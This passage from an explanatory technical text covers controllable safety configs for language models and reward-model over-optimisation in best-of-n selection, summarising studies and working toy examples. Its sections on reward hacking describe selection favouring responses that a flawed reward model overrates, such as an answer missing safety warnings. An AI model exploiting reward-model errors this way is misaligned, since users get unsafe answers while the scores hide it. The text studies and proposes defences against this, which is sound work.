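A single harmlessness score can't specify which kinds of harm are acceptable. For example, a game company may want graphic fights but no severed limbs. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024; a different team from REAR's) describes such requirements in words. It puts them in a *safety config*, a passage in the system prompt that states what content the model may and may not produce.

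An authorised person, such as a safety expert at the game company, submits the config, and the model provider reviews it and makes any necessary changes. The company's users then get access to the model with that config in place, but they can't write the config themselves.

To train a model to follow such configs, the team sorted risks into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. A config can allow any subset of these, which gives 256 combinations, and ten templates turn each combination into text. The team generated several responses to each prompt and gave each one an error score. The score includes a small penalty for each allowed risk, a medium one for failing to address the request and a large one for each disallowed risk. The team then paired responses so that the preferred one had the lower error score and contained no disallowed risks. They trained the final model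 on 122,000 of these pairs, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

The evaluation multiplies each response's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by 1 if the response is safe under the config and by −1 if it isn't. A refusal usually scores 0. The team also tested filters that replace unsafe responses with refusals, which is close to a fixed minimum with n = 1. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B on the types of config used in training:

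| Training and filter | Helpful and safe (%) | Helpful but unsafe (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard assistant, config in the prompt | 23.7 | 2.0 | 0.182 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only, config in the prompt | 38.3 | 17.9 | 0.165 |
| The same with a perfect filter | 38.3 | 0 | 0.306 |
| Trained to follow configs | 52.0 | 5.2 | 0.408 |
| The same, with the model as its own filter | 45.5 | 3.0 | 0.368 |
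| The same with a perfect filter | 52.0 | 0 | 0.454 |

The perfect filter is GPT-4o, which also judges the final responses, so the rate of unsafe responses with this filter is zero by definition. The filter adds 0.14 to the score of the model that often breaks the config, but only 0.05 to the score of the model trained to follow the config. As in the toy example, selection adds less when the model already follows its prompt well.

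The model is much worse at filtering its own responses. It removes 2.2 percentage points of unsafe responses but also 6.5 points of helpful, safe ones, so the score falls. Requiring a minimum safety score could have the same effect if the checker is inaccurate.

Training the standard assistant to follow safety configs more than doubled its helpful, safe responses, but it also raised the share of unsafe ones from 2.0% to 5.2%, even though nobody had written the configs maliciously. With kinds of config that the model hadn't seen in training, 8.0% of its responses were helpful but unsafe.

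The team also had people judge responses to 200 prompts written for five realistic situations, including the game company. The model trained to follow configs gave helpful, safe responses 77.0% of the time and helpful but unsafe ones 8.0% of the time. The model with only supervised fine-tuning, after people had filtered out its unsafe responses, gave helpful, safe responses 64.5% of the time and no helpful but unsafe ones. The two models' scores were almost equal, at 0.597 and 0.580.

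In the scoring formula, one unsafe response cancels out one equally helpful safe response. The filtered model is the better choice for an operator who thinks an unsafe response does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a safe one does good. That operator needs an accurate filter as well as a model that follows the config. Drawing several responses per prompt before filtering could reduce refusals, but Zhang and colleagues tested only one.

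## When selection exploits errors in the reward model

Drawing more responses makes best-of-n sampling more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to find a bad one that the reward model overrates. *Over-optimisation*, or reward hacking, occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the returned responses falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

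### One wrong score

Suppose the reward model fails to penalize the missing warnings in D and gives it 5 for harmlessness instead of 2. With equal weights, D then scores 5.0 instead of 3.5 and beats C, the full answer with warnings, which scores 4.5.

From lowest to highest, the order is now A, B, C, D. The share of draws that score no higher than each one is 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 1. With four draws, the chance of returning D is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.590. For C it is 0.8⁴ − 0.7⁴ (0.170), for B 0.7⁴ − 0.4⁴ (0.215), and for A 0.4⁴ (0.026). The true average is therefore

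0.026 × 3 + 0.215 × 3.5 + 0.170 × 4.5 + 0.590 × 3.5 = 3.66

| n | Chance of C | Chance of D | Reward model's average | True average | True harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 3.70 | 3.40 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 17% | 59% | 4.54 | 3.66 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 2% | 97% | 4.98 | 3.52 | 2.1 |

The true average rises until n = 4 because refusals disappear and C becomes a little more common. After that, D increasingly replaces C, and the average falls towards D's true score of 3.5. With an accurate reward model, best-of-16 would average 4.31.

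Harmlessness falls from 4.0 with one draw to 2.1 with 16, because almost every user now gets the dose without the warnings. A developer who checked only the weighted sum might still conclude that 16 draws are better, since the sum rises from 3.40 to 3.52.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Human judgments are too expensive to trace this curve in detail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the humans with a "gold-standard" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The team trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the 100,000 response pairs that the gold model labelled. These smaller models then selected among responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, and the gold model scored the responses they chose.

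The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, this curve fits well:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in gold score over a single draw, and d is the square root of the divergence from the original model. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The team chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted the gold score well up to n = 60,000.

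The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The decline is slow because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Under the formula, if the peak were at n = 100, the gain would reach zero at about n = 5 million. A service that draws four or 16 responses is therefore unlikely to lose much on average, although the toy example shows that one common error can do damage at a much smaller n.

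Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More data helped only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, but training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a clear improvement. A larger language model gained less from selection because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

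Random noise alone can't produce the fall. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores one point higher is half a point better on average. Selection then raises quality less than it raises the score, but more selection never lowers average quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unusual responses, for which patterns in the training data no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

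One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado, and the gold model gave it −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55. The gold model also makes mistakes, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' scores are correlated, so the experiment's results may not match people's judgments.

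Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the models trained on its labels have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest gold score at any n. As the number of comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000, this peak rose in line with √(log M). Half of the rise on the fitted curve comes before about 10,000 comparisons, so collecting more soon brings little improvement.

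Their theory gives a reason. It treats the reward model as knowing something only about the responses in its training data, so selection can't gain more than the best of those responses would. With normally distributed quality, the maximum gain is

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted divergence, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further selection can only fit the reward model's errors. Real reward models generalise to new responses, so p is a rough stand-in for something much more complicated.

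The experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for this exact formula. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M fitted that model's results slightly better. Aouad and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons at 300 per prompt, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

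### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how close selection can get to an ideal policy when the reward model is imperfect. Two quantities determine the answer. ε² is the reward model's average squared error over the original model's responses. In the toy example it is 0.2 × 1.5², or 0.45, since only D has the wrong score. The other is *coverage*, which measures how readily the original model produces what the ideal policy would return:

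C = average of π*(y)/π(y), over responses y from the ideal policy

Here π*(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of y under the ideal policy and the original model. A lower C is better. If the ideal policy always gives the full answer with warnings, C is 1/0.1, or 10.

In the worst case, no method that works by drawing and scoring responses can bring the shortfall in true reward below roughly √C · ε. For best-of-n, the shortfall is at most a constant times

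R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √n · ε

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term falls as n grows, because a good response is more likely to be among the draws. The second rises because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as probable as before. An error that was rare under the original model can therefore become up to n times as common.

Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method could guarantee a shortfall proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 can therefore lead to a shortfall of 0.01 rather than 0.001. The two guarantees nearly match if the ideal policy never makes any response much more probable than the original model does, which is a stricter requirement than good coverage on average.

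Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism, which returns a response y with probability close to

π(y) · max{0, (r(y) − λ)/β}

where r(y) is the reward model's score, β sets the degree of caution, and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The method estimates λ from a batch of draws, then accepts or rejects responses at random to match these probabilities. A response with a very high score gets only a limited boost, however many responses the system draws. Once n is large enough for the chosen β, the guarantee no longer weakens as n grows, and with the right β it matches the best possible rate. Finding that β requires some knowledge of C and ε.

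In the toy example, β = 0.4 gives λ = 3.5. C then has a probability of 0.1 × 1/0.4, or 25%, and D has 0.2 × 1.5/0.4, or 75%. The average true score is 3.75, higher than best-of-n achieves at any n. Pessimism protects against inflated scores on rare responses, but D is common, so three users in four still get it. A penalty based on probability alone would even favour D over C, because the original model produces D twice as often.

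Huang and colleagues tested the method on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, with four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the changes in accuracy compared with a single draw were:

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 (%) | InferenceTimePessimism (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
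| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |

Pessimism prevented the loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Using a better reward model mattered much more than changing the selection method. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the team used the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192. On two other benchmarks, many of the differences were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues point out that answers to these tasks are only right or wrong and that, under their theory, best-of-n should do well on such tasks.

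Two papers from 2026 look for remedies that work at large n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the idea that reward models fail on responses unlike those they trained on. On GSM8K, its pessimistic method kept improving as n grew, while ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the statistics of extreme values to predict whether performance will keep improving or eventually fall. Its method beat best-of-n on the datasets with reward hacking while using much less computation.

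Sriraman and Block, who judge methods by win rate, found that best-of-n is still open to reward hacking. They proved that a variant of it eliminates reward hacking, and that earlier approaches are suboptimal in win rate.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that keeping the system close to the original model can fail completely as a safeguard if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error.

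In their first theorem, they prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the original model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its divergence is arbitrarily close to zero. They construct such a policy by choosing a very high threshold t and raising the probability of scores above t to c/t. This adds about c to the average score, since each of these responses scores at least t. The divergence shrinks to zero as t grows, because heavy tails make such scores less rare than light tails would. If V is light-tailed, true quality hardly changes, so nearly all of the gain in score is error.

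A second pair of theorems applies more directly to selection. They concern the average of V among responses whose score exceeds a threshold, which are the responses that strict rejection sampling returns. Best-of-n behaves similarly, with a threshold that rises with n. If X and V are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average of V falls back to the original model's average as the threshold rises. If the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

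The difference comes from how high scores arise. Suppose quality V and error X both follow standard normal distributions. A score of 10 then most likely combines a V of 5 with an X of 5, because two fairly large values are more probable than one enormous one. If X instead follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, a score of 10 is more likely to come from one enormous error. Responses with that score have an average quality of only about 0.4, and at a score of 100 the average falls to 0.04.

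Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores were mostly light-tailed. They scored random strings of tokens and 16,000 responses from a chat model, and searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a divergence of over 13. The search couldn't cover every possible string, and newer reward models may behave differently.

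Even with light-tailed errors, strong selection can fail to improve quality if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a reward model that is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for average ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores go to average responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, so strong selection doesn't improve quality. They suggest that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation. The error in the toy example also depends on quality, since it occurs only on an answer that lacks its warnings.

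### When one reward model labels and selects

In the two-step pipeline, developers can use the same reward model to label the training data and to select the output, so its errors affect both steps.

If the reward model overlooks D's missing warnings, D is labeled 5 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness in the training data. No other answer has that label, so a prompt that requests 5 and 5 produces D every time. The selector gives D a perfect score, and drawing more responses makes no difference. Because the obtained scores match the requested ones exactly, the developer's measurements don't reveal that every user gets an unsafe answer.

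A request for 5 and 4 would still produce C despite the faulty label. But for equal weights, the p = ∞ conversion rule requests the maximum score on both objectives. No response in the data would match that request if the labels were accurate, so the only match is the mislabeled response. Requesting high scores selects overrated responses for the same reason that using a large n does.

Further training can make this worse. In the online stage of Rewards-in-Context, the same reward models label the new responses, so D would pass the filter with its label of 5 and 5, and the next round would contain more examples of it. This may partly explain why the method's front collapsed when Lee and colleagues rescored its responses with other reward models.

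A separate selector can catch some of these errors. Suppose a real model, prompted for 5 and 5, gives D 90% of the time and C the other 10%. With 16 draws, an accurate selector returns C 81% of the time, while the faulty selector almost never does. If the model gives only D, an accurate selector can at best reject it for falling below a safety minimum. To do more, it needs some draws from prompts with other requests, such as 5 and 4.

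The selector has to make different mistakes from the labeller, and good accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose each overrates 5% of careless answers. When the prompt asks for top scores, the careless answers it produces are mostly ones the labeller overrates. The selector catches 95% of these if its errors are independent of the labeller's, but only about half if it shares half of the labeller's errors, even though its overall accuracy is the same in both cases.

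Reward models trained on similar data, or built from the same language model, probably share many errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that groups of reward models work better when each member is pretrained separately with a different random seed. Training several copies of one base model on different comparisons takes much less compute but leaves them more alike. None of this work compares using one reward model for both labelling and selection with using a separate model for each, so the size of the benefit from separating them is unknown.

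### Errors in a weighted sum

With several objectives, the least accurate reward model can dominate the choice. Suppose true helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The helpfulness scores are exact, but the harmlessness scores contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. If everything is normally distributed and the weights are equal, best-of-16 improves the true qualities by these amounts:

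| Harmlessness scores | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| With errors | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| With errors, divided by their standard deviation | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| With errors, divided by five | 1.61 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

In the second row, the measured harmlessness of the returned response rises by 3.6 points, but its true harmlessness rises by only 0.72. Helpfulness also suffers, even though its scores contain no error, because the selector often picks a response whose harmlessness score is too high by chance. Putting both objectives on a common scale, as in the third row, recovers part of the loss.

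The harmlessness scores have five times the variance of true harmlessness, so dividing them by five gives the best weighted sum. It does this by giving harmlessness little influence on which response is selected. That may suit an objective such as humour, but for safety a developer needs a more accurate reward model or a separate check.

Errors in one objective also do the most harm to the users who care most about it. For a user who puts a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness, D's true score is 2.6, the lowest of the four answers, but the faulty reward model still gives it 5. This user's average true score falls from 3.76 with a single draw to about 2.6 with best-of-16. At equal weights, selection still produced a small gain despite the same error.

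### Tuning n and softening the choice

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer responses. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method, HedgeTune, for finding the best n. A developer collects responses with scores from both the reward model and a better judge, which can be too slow or expensive for everyday use. Let u be the share of responses that score lower on the reward model, and q(u) the average quality at that level according to the judge. The average quality under best-of-n is the integral of q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, and HedgeTune finds where its slope with respect to n is zero:

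∫ q(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

In the toy example, the solution is about 4.3, which rounds to 4. The calculation needs only the scores and runs once, so it adds no computation to each request.

Khalaf and colleagues also offer a theorem that any bounded measure of quality has at most one peak or trough as n changes. This is too broad, although it holds if quality rises and then falls as the reward model's score increases. For a counterexample, suppose responses are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good response 41% of the time at n = 1, 63% at n = 3, 30% at n = 20 and 99% at n = 500. Developers should therefore check a wide range of n instead of stopping at the first decline.

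Putting scores in the prompt makes n harder to tune. Without them, n = 4 is best for the faulty reward model in the toy example. If the requested helpfulness is 5, an ideal model gives C a third of the time and D otherwise, for an average of 3.83 with one draw. Four draws lower the average to 3.51, because the selector returns C only if all four are C, so the best n is now 1. A developer would have to tune n for different requests and weights, and the right value may also vary between prompts.

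*Soft best-of-n* still draws n responses but picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(κr), where r is the reward model's score. A large κ almost always picks the top-scoring response, while κ = 0 ignores the scores. Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a reward model they had made inaccurate only for the top 5% of responses. From about n = 50, the best κ gave around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also tested it with 44-million-parameter reward models trained on noisy labels. When over-optimisation occurred, a well-chosen κ reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline.

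Their other method, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of responses at random and returns the highest-scoring one. If the scores are uniformly distributed, it comes very close to the ideal RLHF solution with only one setting to tune. That solution still relies on the reward model, so the setting needs the same calibration.

Softer selection doesn't help much in the toy example. With many draws and the best κ, the true average is 3.63, slightly below the 3.66 of best-of-4. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also found a modest benefit in a test on simulated robots, where a scoring model chose among 75 candidate actions based on both safety and task success. When the robot responded less strongly than expected, soft selection raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%.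 When it responded too strongly, a different setting raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. No single setting was best for both measures under every type of error.

### Using several reward models

Differences between the scores from a group of reward models, or *ensemble*, can reveal errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the scores differ. With best-of-n, selecting by the lowest score or the penalised average led to no over-optimisation, up to 12,500 draws. Selecting by the plain average led to over-optimisation when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Almost every ensemble did better than a single reward model.

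If one of three reward models gives D a 5 for harmlessness and the others give it a 2, taking the lowest score gives D a 2, and C wins again. Taking the average gives D a 3, so its weighted sum is 4.0 and it also loses to C. But if all three models fail to penalize the missing warnings and give D a 5, neither rule helps. Ensembles therefore reduce only the errors that differ between members.

They also multiply the computation needed for scoring. In the earlier serving example, two reward models used 272 trillion operations to score 16 responses. Five reward models for each objective would use 1,360 trillion, raising the total for a request from 408 trillion to about 1,500 trillion. The ten models would need 160 GB of memory, twice what the GPU has. *Scalable Ensembling* avoids most of this by sharing one language model between the members, giving each its own small output layer, and using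 the lowest score. But when members share nearly all their parameters, their scores can differ in fewer ways, and the errors that matter most in this pipeline are those that the labeller and every selector have in common.
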